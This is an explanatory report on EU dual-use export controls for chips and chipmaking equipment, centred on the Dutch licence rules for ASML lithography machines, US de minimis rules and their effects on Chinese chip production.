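# EU Export Controls on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing

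## What are EU dual-use export controls, and who decides them?

EU dual-use export controls require companies, universities and individuals to get a government licence before they send certain civilian goods, software or technology out of the European Union, because those items also have military uses. The law calls them dual-use items, and typical examples are machine tools, encryption software, lasers and chipmaking equipment. Most of these exports go ahead, but officials can first ask who the buyer is and how the item will be used, and can refuse the licence. Member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024, equal to 3% of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on that year's licensing.

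The governing law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually known as the Dual-Use Regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021), a network of research institutes, identifies predecessors from December 1994 and May 2009.

Export controls involve both security, which is mostly a national matter in the EU, and trade, which is mostly a common one. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the European Court of Justice held in two 1995 cases, Werner and Leifer, that a restriction on exports belongs to the EU's common trade policy even when its aims are foreign policy and security. The controls are therefore set out in an EU regulation. International regimes agree by consensus which items to control, and the Commission adds those items to a common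 EU list called Annex I, but a national body, the competent authority, decides each licence application. Governments and the Commission now disagree over whether to keep this division of responsibilities.

### AI chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to tens of billions of transistors, tiny switches that together do arithmetic. Designers give most of the space on an AI chip to multiplying and adding many numbers at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists almost entirely of this arithmetic, so an AI chip does it far faster than a laptop's general-purpose processor, which handles varied instructions a few at a time. Operators install AI chips by the thousand in data centres. Armed forces want them because the hardware that trains a chatbot can also sift surveillance images or simulate a weapon.

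To fit more transistors on a chip, manufacturers have to draw them smaller, which they do by lithography. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The coating changes where the light lands, and other machines then etch away or deposit material along the pattern. The factory repeats this cycle layer by layer until the circuit is complete. Shorter wavelengths of light give finer lines, which allow smaller transistors.

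The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter most here use light of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and focus it with lenses. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every known material, including glass, absorbs that light, so the machines have to steer it with very precise mirrors. To produce the light, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, an EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

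DUV is the older technology, but it can also make newer chips. "Immersion" machines sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can also expose the same layer several times with different masks, which prints a denser pattern than a single exposure allows but takes longer and produces more defective chips. Because of these capabilities, governments that had settled the question of EUV went on to argue about DUV.

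Europe's main strength in the semiconductor industry is in the machines used to make chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, while Europe's large chipmakers sell mainly to carmakers and industry. The licensing figures, though partial, are consistent with this. The European Commission reported that equipment for making and testing semiconductors accounted for 9% of the value of individual and general licences in 2024, behind only nuclear items and information security. That breakdown excludes global licences, which cover 47% of all authorised value. An EU licence requirement for AI chips therefore applies largely to imported chips being re-exported, whereas a European government controls exports from the only supplier of EUV machines.

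### How an item gets onto the list

Annex I draws on four international regimes, which are groups of supplier countries with shared control lists. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and their parts. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use items, including chips and chipmaking machines.

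The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea and every EU member state except Cyprus. China and Taiwan are not members. The EU itself is not a member either, although it is a member of the Australia Group and an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Wassenaar members commit to controlling the items on the common lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a given sale.

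All four regimes add items by consensus, so one member can block any new item, and Russia has reportedly done so in Wassenaar for emerging technologies. While the members agreed, the rule helped exporters, because a Dutch company that needed a licence for a machine knew that its Japanese and American competitors needed one too.

A regime's decision does not bind a European exporter until the Commission has put it into EU law. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I by delegated act, in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. The Commission first consults experts from each member state. Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two more. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it.

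The Commission normally updates the list once a year, and the updates lag behind the regimes' decisions. The update that took effect in November 2024 incorporated decisions the regimes had made in 2023. The Commission has little discretion by design, since it may list only items that member states have already committed to control. But Article 17 refers to "commitments" without mentioning consensus, and since 2025 the Commission has relied on that wording to list chips on which the regimes had reached no agreement.

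The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five-year terms, starting on 9 September 2021, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a term ends. The Commission had to report to them on its use of the power by December 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on that use is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for opposing a renewal had passed. By December 2025, the Commission had adopted seven delegated acts, six to update the control list and one to remove Russia from the destinations covered by the EU's general licences.

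### One machine, from classification to customs

Suppose that a Dutch manufacturer sells an EUV lithography machine to a chipmaker in South Korea.

The manufacturer begins by classifying the machine. Annex I has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion), and electronics is Category 3. A letter then gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for the machines that produce and test them, C for materials, D for software and E for technology (know-how). The next three digits show the entry's origin. Numbers below 100 come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 100s from the Missile Technology Control Regime, the 200s from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 300s from the Australia Group. The 500s, added in 2025, are for items that no regime has agreed by consensus to control.

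Annex I lists lithography machines under 3B001.f. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) gives the January 2022 wording, which covers machines whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres and machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. An EUV machine meets the wavelength test because its light source operates at 13.5 nanometres. Article 3 requires a licence to export anything in Annex I, whatever the destination, so the manufacturer needs one of the four kinds available.

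| Kind of licence | Who issues it | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The competent authority | One named exporter | One or more items for one end-user or consignee outside the EU |
| Global | The competent authority | One named exporter | A type or category of items, for one or more named end-users or countries |
| National general | A member state, under its own law | Any exporter established in that state that meets the conditions | Items and destinations that the state regards as low-risk |
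| EU general (EU001 to EU008) | The EU, in Annex II of the Regulation | Any exporter in the EU that meets the conditions | Specified items to specified countries |

EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the law, lists the large project authorisation as a fifth kind of licence, but Article 12 treats it as an individual or global licence for one large project, such as building a plant. It can last up to four years.

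Exporters look first at general licences, because these require no application for each sale. The broadest, EU001, covers nearly all Annex I items, excluding a list of especially sensitive ones, for export to ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. According to the *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, an exporter must cite EU001 on the customs declaration, must notify the competent authority within 30 days of first using it, and may not use it after learning that the goods could serve a weapons programme. The Dutch manufacturer could have shipped on these terms if the buyer had been in Japan.

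EU001 does not cover exports to South Korea. EU002 does, but only for a short list of items that includes no chipmaking machines. EU007 would let the manufacturer send controlled software and know-how, but not hardware, to a wholly owned subsidiary there. National general licences are of little help either. Eight member states use them, according to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), a compilation of national measures. Germany has thirteen, and the Netherlands has one, which covers information-security products.

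That leaves an individual or a global licence. A manufacturer with a single order would ask for an individual licence. One that ships to the same South Korean factories year after year would prefer a global licence, which normally requires an internal compliance programme, meaning written procedures for screening customers and orders. Either way, the manufacturer applies in the member state where it is established. In the Netherlands, the authorities are the Foreign Ministry and a customs office in Groningen. France gives the task to its economy ministry, Portugal gives it to the tax and customs authority, and Belgium has a separate office for each of its three regions.

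The application has to identify the end-user, the country of destination and the use the buyer will make of the machine. For an individual licence the authority will usually also want an end-use statement, a declaration of what the machine is for. The officials weigh four groups of considerations under Article 15:

- international commitments, including those made in the regimes
- sanctions
- national foreign and security policy, human rights among them
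- the intended end-use and the risk of diversion, meaning that the goods end up with somebody else

The article does not rank or score these criteria, so two authorities can apply them to the same facts and lawfully reach opposite results.

Other member states have some say before the decision, but the Commission has no vote at any stage. The Dutch authority must check whether another country has already refused an essentially identical transaction. If one has, the Dutch must consult it, but they may still grant the licence if they explain why to the other member states and the Commission. A government that sees a threat to its essential security interests can ask the Dutch to refuse, but the resulting talks are not binding. Another member state can veto an individual licence only if the machine is located there. If the machine were in a warehouse in Germany, for example, the Dutch would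 have to consult the German authority, and a German objection within ten working days would bind them.

EU law sets no deadline for deciding a licence application. Luxembourg promises a decision within 60 working days of a complete application, according to Guichet.lu's *Export of dual-use items*, a government guide. Individual and global licences last up to two years unless the licensing authority decides otherwise. Luxembourg has set one year for individual licences and three for global ones.

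A Dutch licence is valid throughout the EU, so the manufacturer can ship the machine from Rotterdam or fly it out of Frankfurt. In either case, the manufacturer must show customs that it has the licence. Customs can hold the machine for ten working days, or 30 in exceptional cases, if the country of departure suspects that the licensing authority overlooked something. If that authority stands by its licence, customs must release the machine. The manufacturer must keep its records for five years.

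The European Parliament and Council defined "export" to include emailing controlled software or technology to someone outside the EU, giving them electronic access to it, or describing the technology to them over the telephone. Most items need no licence to move between member states. A German supplier can deliver mirrors for the machine to the Dutch factory without one, as long as the paperwork states that the goods are subject to control if they leave the EU.

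### When the item is not on the list

Suppose now that the South Korean buyer orders an immersion DUV machine. Its light has a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres, which is not "shorter than 193", so everything depends on the feature size. Entry 3B001.f takes this from a formula and not from a test of the machine:

minimum feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and the best immersion machines reach 1.35. EurLexa, a site that mirrors EU law, gives the constant K as 0.35. For light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the result is 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is above the 45-nanometre threshold. One of the most advanced machines that Europe sells therefore fell just outside Annex I under the 2022 wording.

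Article 4, the catch-all control, requires a licence for an unlisted item when the competent authority tells the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. The European Commission found that fifteen have done this in full and Belgium in part, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. The catch-all applies to one transaction at a time and depends on someone knowing or suspecting what the buyer intends, so it is better suited to a front company ordering pumps for a nuclear programme than to a commercial chip factory whose output could go anywhere.

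Article 9 allows a member state to ban exports of unlisted items or require a license for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. A government can also use it to draw up a national control list. The government must notify the Commission and the other member states and give its precise reasons, but it does not need their consent. The Dutch order on advanced chipmaking equipment is based on this article.

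Article 10 lets the authorities of one member state require a licence for items on another's national list, once the Commission has published that list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Global Sanctions, 2026) reports that the Commission issued its latest compilation of these lists in July 2026. For example, a company in Germany would need a licence under Article 10 to export a machine that only the Dutch list covers, but only after the German authority had told it that the machine might serve a use of concern for public security or human rights.

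## Why did the Netherlands restrict chipmaking machines, and with what effect?

The Netherlands first blocked an ASML sale to China without passing any new law. EUV machines were already in Annex I, so the government could stop an export by withholding the licence. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but ASML's licence to deliver it expired in 2019 and the government did not renew it. According to Verdict's trade-press report *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*, American pressure is why the Dutch have never let ASML ship EUV machines to Chinese customers.

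The best immersion DUV machines fell just outside Annex I, so the Dutch government had to write its own list to control them.

### The letter of March 2023 and the order of June

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers complained that foreign competitors could keep selling to China. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, summarised many such comments, including a warning that foreign machines outside American control could undercut the policy. The most important competitors were in Japan and the Netherlands.

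The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced national export controls on 8 March 2023 in her *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures*. The Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023) describes them as consistent with the American measures of October 2022. Japan also announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023.

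Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists three aims for the Dutch measure: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons of mass destruction, avoiding long-term strategic dependencies, and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. The third aim is hard to reconcile with Article 9, which covers only public security and human rights. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, suggests that the government also treated dependencies and leadership as matters of public security.

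Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the order as published in the Dutch government gazette, dates from 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. According to its explanatory note, advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons systems, so officials need to check the buyer and the intended use before a machine leaves the country. The note refers to the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, which is safer legal ground, and does not mention technological leadership, China or the United States.

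The order covered lithography machines, certain equipment for depositing or growing thin layers on a wafer, EUV pellicles (the membranes that keep dust off an EUV mask), and the related software and know-how. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards, since very few Dutch companies make such equipment.

The requirement applies to exports to any country outside the EU. Ministers have consistently called the policy country-neutral. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, a later trade minister, traces that neutrality to the Dual-Use Regulation in an exchange with a member of parliament, *De Amerikaanse MATCH Act en de gevolgen daarvan voor ASML* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). Officials judge each application on its merits, so a licence requirement is not an export ban. In practice, the publicly known refusals concern China. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation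 export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly withdrawn a licence for two advanced immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. The order allows the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

### What the overlay limits measure

The June order brought immersion machines under control by changing one number in a formula. With Annex I's constant K of 0.35, even the best immersion machines had come out above the 45-nanometre limit on feature size. The Dutch order kept the limit but set K at 0.25:

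0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

With the new constant, a 193-nanometre machine meets the test if its numerical aperture is at least 0.25 × 193 ÷ 45, or about 1.07. The numerical aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so a "dry" machine cannot meet the test. The formula therefore separates modern immersion machines from the older DUV machines that chipmakers use for less demanding work.

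A second test separates the better immersion machines from the rest by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of one already on the wafer. The order uses a measure called dedicated chuck overlay, which compares two patterns that the same machine has exposed. (The chuck is the table that holds the wafer.) A lower figure means a more accurate machine. From September 2023, the Dutch required a licence for immersion machines with a maximum overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

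Overlay matters because of repeated exposure, also called multi-patterning. At the formula's limit, a single exposure prints lines about 36 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width. A factory that wants a denser pattern can print half of the lines first and the other half between them, giving lines and gaps of about 18 nanometres. If the second exposure lands 2.4 nanometres to one side, the gap on that side shrinks by 13%. With four interleaved exposures, the gaps are only about 9 nanometres, and the same error takes up 27% of a gap, compared with 17% for an error of 1.5 nanometres. Large errors make the chip fail by causing neighbouring lines to touch or leaving a connection in the wrong place. Factories can avoid some of these alignments by growing the extra lines along the sides of the first set, but they still need accurate exposures to cut the lines to length.

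ASML interpreted the Dutch limit as covering its NXT:2000i and all later immersion models. The NXT:1980Di fell outside the limit by a tenth of a nanometre. Van Gerven (2023), in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government*, gives that model's overlay as 1.6 nanometres or better and describes it as the least advanced immersion machine ASML sold. It was still good enough for multi-patterning, and ASML's product brief, quoted in Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*, recommended it as a cost-effective machine for that purpose.

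### How Washington reached the older machines

The United States moved to close this gap on 17 October 2023. American export law applies to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts and software exceed a set share of its value, known as the *de minimis* level. For most destinations, including China, that level is 25%. For example, a hypothetical Dutch machine that sells for €60 million and contains €9 million of controlled American components would have 15% American content, so the manufacturer could ship it to China without American permission.

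The Bureau of Industry and Security cut the threshold for controlled American content to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, so any such content would now bring a machine under US law. ASML makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so it could not realistically sell one without American content. The company had previously kept that content below 25%, as van Gerven explains. The change let Washington control exports of machines that the Dutch had deliberately left unrestricted.

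The new threshold applied only to machines that would be used to develop or produce advanced chips, which for logic chips means roughly the "16/14-nanometre" generation and anything newer. (These names refer to generations of manufacturing technology and no longer match the size of any part of the chip.) A Chinese factory making older chips for cars could still buy an NXT:1980i without an American licence. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts that the model was off limits for "a handful of fabs" (chip factories) and that most Chinese customers were unaffected.

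The threshold also did not apply if the exporting country had put the same equipment on its own control list. Japan already qualified because it had listed immersion lithography equipment in July 2023, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's current rules. The Dutch government could regain authority over the 1970i and 1980i only by agreeing to control them, since the United States would otherwise license the sensitive sales itself.

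### The Dutch takeover and later extensions

The Dutch government accepted that arrangement on 6 September 2024. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres to the Dutch controls from the next day, the same range as in the American rule. ASML welcomed the change as a harmonisation in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). It said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export the NXT:1970i and 1980i, citing the exception in the American rule.

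| Maximum overlay of the immersion machine | ASML models | September 2023 | November 2023 | September 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, EU list |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i | No licence | US licence if for advanced chips | Dutch licence, national list | Dutch licence, national list |

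The transfer also widened the requirement. The United States had required a licence only for machines going to advanced factories, whereas the Dutch order covers every sale outside the EU. The Dutch government expected little extra work, forecasting nine more applications at first and five a year after that. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), it stressed that officials would decide case by case. Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that the United States was coercing other countries into tighter controls.

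In December 2024, the United States imposed further restrictions on chipmaking equipment but exempted ASML and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines. Van Gerven (2024) warned in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown* that this could change if the Netherlands adopted the same rules, as it had done before. Six weeks later, the Dutch published their second extension, which took effect on 1 April 2025.

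This one reached well beyond lithography machines. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) added more deposition equipment, cleaning equipment, and inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on a patterned wafer. Other additions bear directly on multi-patterning:

- machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres and have certain other features, which help a factory correct its alignment
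- software that adjusts the design of DUV masks to compensate for the way light distorts a pattern
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1%

The last of these extended Dutch control to machines that had already left the country. A Chinese factory that owns an immersion machine may still need a Dutch licence to make it faster. The Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), named after the trade minister Reinette Klever, justified the extension by citing greater security risks and technological change.

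In the most recent change to its list, the Netherlands removed several of these machines when the EU put them on Annex I in November 2025, and added no new items. Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) moved immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less to the EU entry, along with EUV pellicles and some deposition equipment. The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the national list, as did the throughput upgrades and the inspection machines. Customs converted existing licences automatically. The Netherlands does not appear to have extended its list in 2026.

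The sequence of events makes it unlikely that Dutch security assessments alone produced these rules. The September 2024 limits match an American range to the hundredth of a nanometre, and they took effect in the form that the American exception required. But the Dutch did not simply copy the United States, since they published the 1.50-nanometre limit in June 2023, four months before it appeared in the American rule, and declined for over a year to control the 1980i. Sjoerdsma also told parliament in May 2026 that the Netherlands shares its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, while objecting to any country imposing its export law on another.

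### What China bought

The controls did not cut China off from lithography in their first two years, when ASML's sales there rose. China's share of ASML's machine sales was about 14% in 2022, 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. The letter had given customers nearly six months' notice and the order of June 2023 gave them two, so anyone who feared a refusal had time to ask for early delivery. ASML was also working through a backlog of older Chinese orders while customers elsewhere were buying less.

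Press reports put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at both 29.1% and 33%. The 33% is probably its share of machine sales, which ASML reports in its quarterly results, and the 29.1% its share of all revenue, including servicing and upgrades, which ASML reports in its annual accounts. China's share of machine sales is higher because it buys relatively more machines than services. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) applies the 33% to total revenue of €32.7 billion, which would imply Chinese sales of €10.8 billion, compared with €9.5 billion at 29.1%.

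China's share has since fallen. Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that China accounted for 23% of machine sales in the third quarter of 2026, and that ASML expects about 20% for the whole year. Most of this fall comes from a boom in orders elsewhere, as chipmakers expand to supply AI data centres, rather than from the controls. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, and 20% of that is about €9 billion. Chinese spending would then be only 6% lower than in 2025 if the 29.1% figure is right, or 17% lower on the other figure.

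China therefore has a large stock of machines. IO+ reports that over 300 ASML systems operate there, but does not separate immersion machines from simpler ones. It also reports that CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of memory chips, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Deliveries also continue. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House of Representatives' committee on China, complained in April 2026 that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China that autumn.

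These revenue figures do not prove that the licence requirement had no effect. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued on the day of the minister's letter, had already predicted no material effect on the company's finances. The requirement was never meant to stop all sales, and total revenue does not show which models the government refused to license or which factories went without them. A better test of the requirement's effect is what Chinese factories can make.

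### What Chinese factories make with DUV machines

At the end of August 2023, days before the Dutch order took effect, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made in China. The chip was at least one generation beyond the 14-nanometre level that, in van Gerven's account, Washington considered safe. SMIC had no EUV machine and relied on multi-patterning with DUV. The phone showed that immersion machines already in China were sufficient for advanced chips, which weakened the case for leaving the 1980i uncontrolled. It is not evidence of whether the Dutch licence requirement works, because it came out before the requirement applied.

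In December 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had since made a newer Huawei phone chip with a denser process, again without EUV. The chip was still clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC and Samsung had been selling for about five years.

Multi-patterning makes such chips possible but expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine exposes 240 wafers an hour. If one layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes that layer on 60 wafers an hour, so the factory needs four times as many machines for the same output, plus more etching and deposition equipment. Defects add to the cost. If each exposure spoils 2% of the chips, four exposures leave 92% of them intact, but 30 leave 55%. An EUV machine can print many of these layers in one exposure. SMIC's actual figures are secret, but these added costs explain why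 a government might tolerate some Chinese production of advanced chips and still want to limit the number and accuracy of the machines.

It also explains why volume is a more useful measure than the best chip on sale. A phone maker can absorb the cost of a poor yield on a luxury model, but an AI data centre needs hundreds of thousands of large chips, which are more likely to contain defects. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has been expanding since, so his estimate is a poor guide to output in late 2026. The Dutch controls are also not the only cause of the shortfall. American restrictions on other equipment, the lack of EUV, and limited supplies of the fast memory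 that AI chips need also reduce output.

The evidence of an effect is strongest for the oldest restriction, the one on EUV machines. Chinese factories have had to keep using DUV machines far past the point at which their competitors switched to EUV, and they remain behind. The effect of the controls on immersion DUV machines is harder to see, because China bought so many of these machines before and after the Dutch imposed the controls.

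### Do the curbs speed up Chinese competitors?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned in September 2026 that tightening restrictions too far could accelerate China's efforts to develop its own chipmaking equipment, and so create the stronger competitor that the controls are supposed to prevent. The commercial reasoning is that a Chinese factory has little reason to risk its production on an unproven local machine if it can buy a reliable Dutch one. If it cannot, it becomes the local supplier's first customer, absorbs the losses from early failures and gives the supplier the experience it needs to improve. ASML meanwhile loses revenue that would have funded research.

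ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but part of it has a precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it stopped controlling a type of etching equipment in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement had begun to supply it. Once a buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere, a licence requirement only hurts the exporter. The same could happen with lithography. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

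The prototype fits Fouquet's theory, since China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, but it fits equally well with the explanation that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. China was subsidising its chip industry for years before 2019, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the goal of self-sufficiency in China's five-year plan as a reason for the controls. A government with that goal would probably want its own EUV machine whatever ASML was allowed to sell. In that case, sales of Dutch machines would help Chinese chipmakers in the meantime without persuading the state to stop developing its own. The dispute is about how much the curbs add to an effort already under way, which nobody has measured.

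Supporters of tighter controls reply that machines are still the easiest part of the chip industry to control. A smuggler can carry a valuable quantity of chips in a suitcase, but a lithography machine is enormous, only a few companies make them, and the buyer still needs the manufacturer after the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this dependence in 2023, when a commenter warned that Chinese factories might resell equipment to military suppliers. The agency accepted the concern but answered that equipment makers usually have staff on site. Those staff would presumably notice if a machine were removed.

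Governments can still influence the use of machines that have already been exported, because the machines need maintenance. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing their equipment, which is why the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict servicing as well as sales. Given the stockpiles of immersion machines, restricting their servicing would now have more effect than banning new sales. It is also the measure most likely to produce the result Fouquet fears, because it would threaten every Chinese factory that uses a Dutch machine, including those that make ordinary chips and have so far had no reason to change supplier.

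The case for refusing sales is therefore stronger for EUV machines than for older immersion machines. China already has every reason to develop its own EUV machines, so selling them now would give up a clear lead, and it is doubtful that doing so would reduce Chinese research. Refusing to sell immersion machines has less benefit because China already has many and is technically closer to making a substitute. The Dutch policy of refusing EUV exports outright and licensing immersion machines case by case roughly matches this difference.

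### The suspected EUV machine in China

An American accusation in June 2026 challenged the idea that such machines are easy to track. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. If true, this would have been the most serious known failure of the Dutch controls.

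ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component or module specially designed for one. It added that its most advanced EUV systems weigh 180 tonnes and are about the size of a school bus, which would make them very difficult to move in secret. ASML's denial does not rule out resale by a customer in another country. But that customer would have had to hide the loss from ASML's engineers, and the new owner would have had to run one of the most complicated machines in the world without ASML's help. Washington has not published any evidence.

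Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told the Dutch parliament on 10 July that the authorities act when they find grounds for enforcement, and that there were none at that time. The minister declined to say whether the United States had shared any information, but agreed that unproven allegations should not determine Dutch export controls. An internal memo from a week earlier, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), was blunter and described the contents of the Bloomberg article as "geruchten", or rumours.

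## What happens when member states adopt their own control lists?

A national control list covers only exports from the country that adopted it. For example, the Dutch order on chipmaking machines does not require a company exporting from Poland to apply for a licence. Articles 9 and 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation allow other governments to follow such a list but do not require them to, and outsiders often cannot tell which governments have done so.

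### From a national order to an EU compilation

A government does not have to notify the Commission and the other member states of its list until after adopting it, so they may first learn of the list when it is already law. It must also notify them of every amendment.

The Commission publishes these notifications in two forms. Its information note covers national measures of every kind, from general licences to the names of customs offices, and has no legal effect in other countries. A separate compilation reproduces the control lists in every official EU language. Only the compilation triggers Article 10, according to the European Commission's White Paper. The first compilation appeared on 20 October 2023 with the Dutch and Spanish lists, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU compiling national export controls lists*. By then the Dutch order had been in force for seven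 weeks. The European Commission's *Zestawienie krajowych wykazów kontrolnych* (2024) is the Polish edition of a later compilation, and the most recent compilation dates from July 2026.

Suppose a distributor in Warsaw wants to re-export AI chips that meet Finland's definition but not the EU's. Poland has adopted no measures under Article 9, so the distributor would normally need no licence. The Polish authority can still require one under Article 10 by telling the distributor that the chips may be put to a use of concern. *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes the same procedure for Finnish companies.

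The Polish authority must report to the Commission and the other member states if it refuses the licence, but not if it grants the licence or never contacts the distributor.

### The lists that cover chips and computing

The European Commission's information note of May 2026 records Article 9 measures in 19 member states, but far fewer have lists that matter for chips. Ten of the 19 notified only a general rule or power to restrict unlisted items. Latvia does have a list, but it covers goods such as night-vision sights and powerful air guns. At least seven countries have adopted entries on chips, chipmaking equipment or computers. Six of them had broadly similar aims:

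| Country | Date | Main chip and computing items | Stated reason or legal ground | In the July 2026 compilation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Adopted May 2023 | Quantum computers; equipment for making and inspecting chips | Public security | Yes |
| Netherlands | In force September 2023 | Lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment | Checking the buyers of machines whose chips could go into weapons | Yes |
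| France | In force March 2024, amended March 2025 | Quantum computers; equipment for designing, making and testing advanced electronic components | Public security | No |
| Italy | Adopted July 2024 | Integrated circuits, EUV masks, etching equipment, quantum computers | Article 9 | No |
| Finland | In force September 2024 | AI chips and computers that contain them; until November 2025, also quantum computers and chipmaking equipment | Preventing undesirable use; keeping access to foreign technology | Yes |
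| Germany | In force by May 2026 | Quantum computers, chips for very low temperatures, etching equipment, know-how for the newest transistors | Public security or human rights | No |

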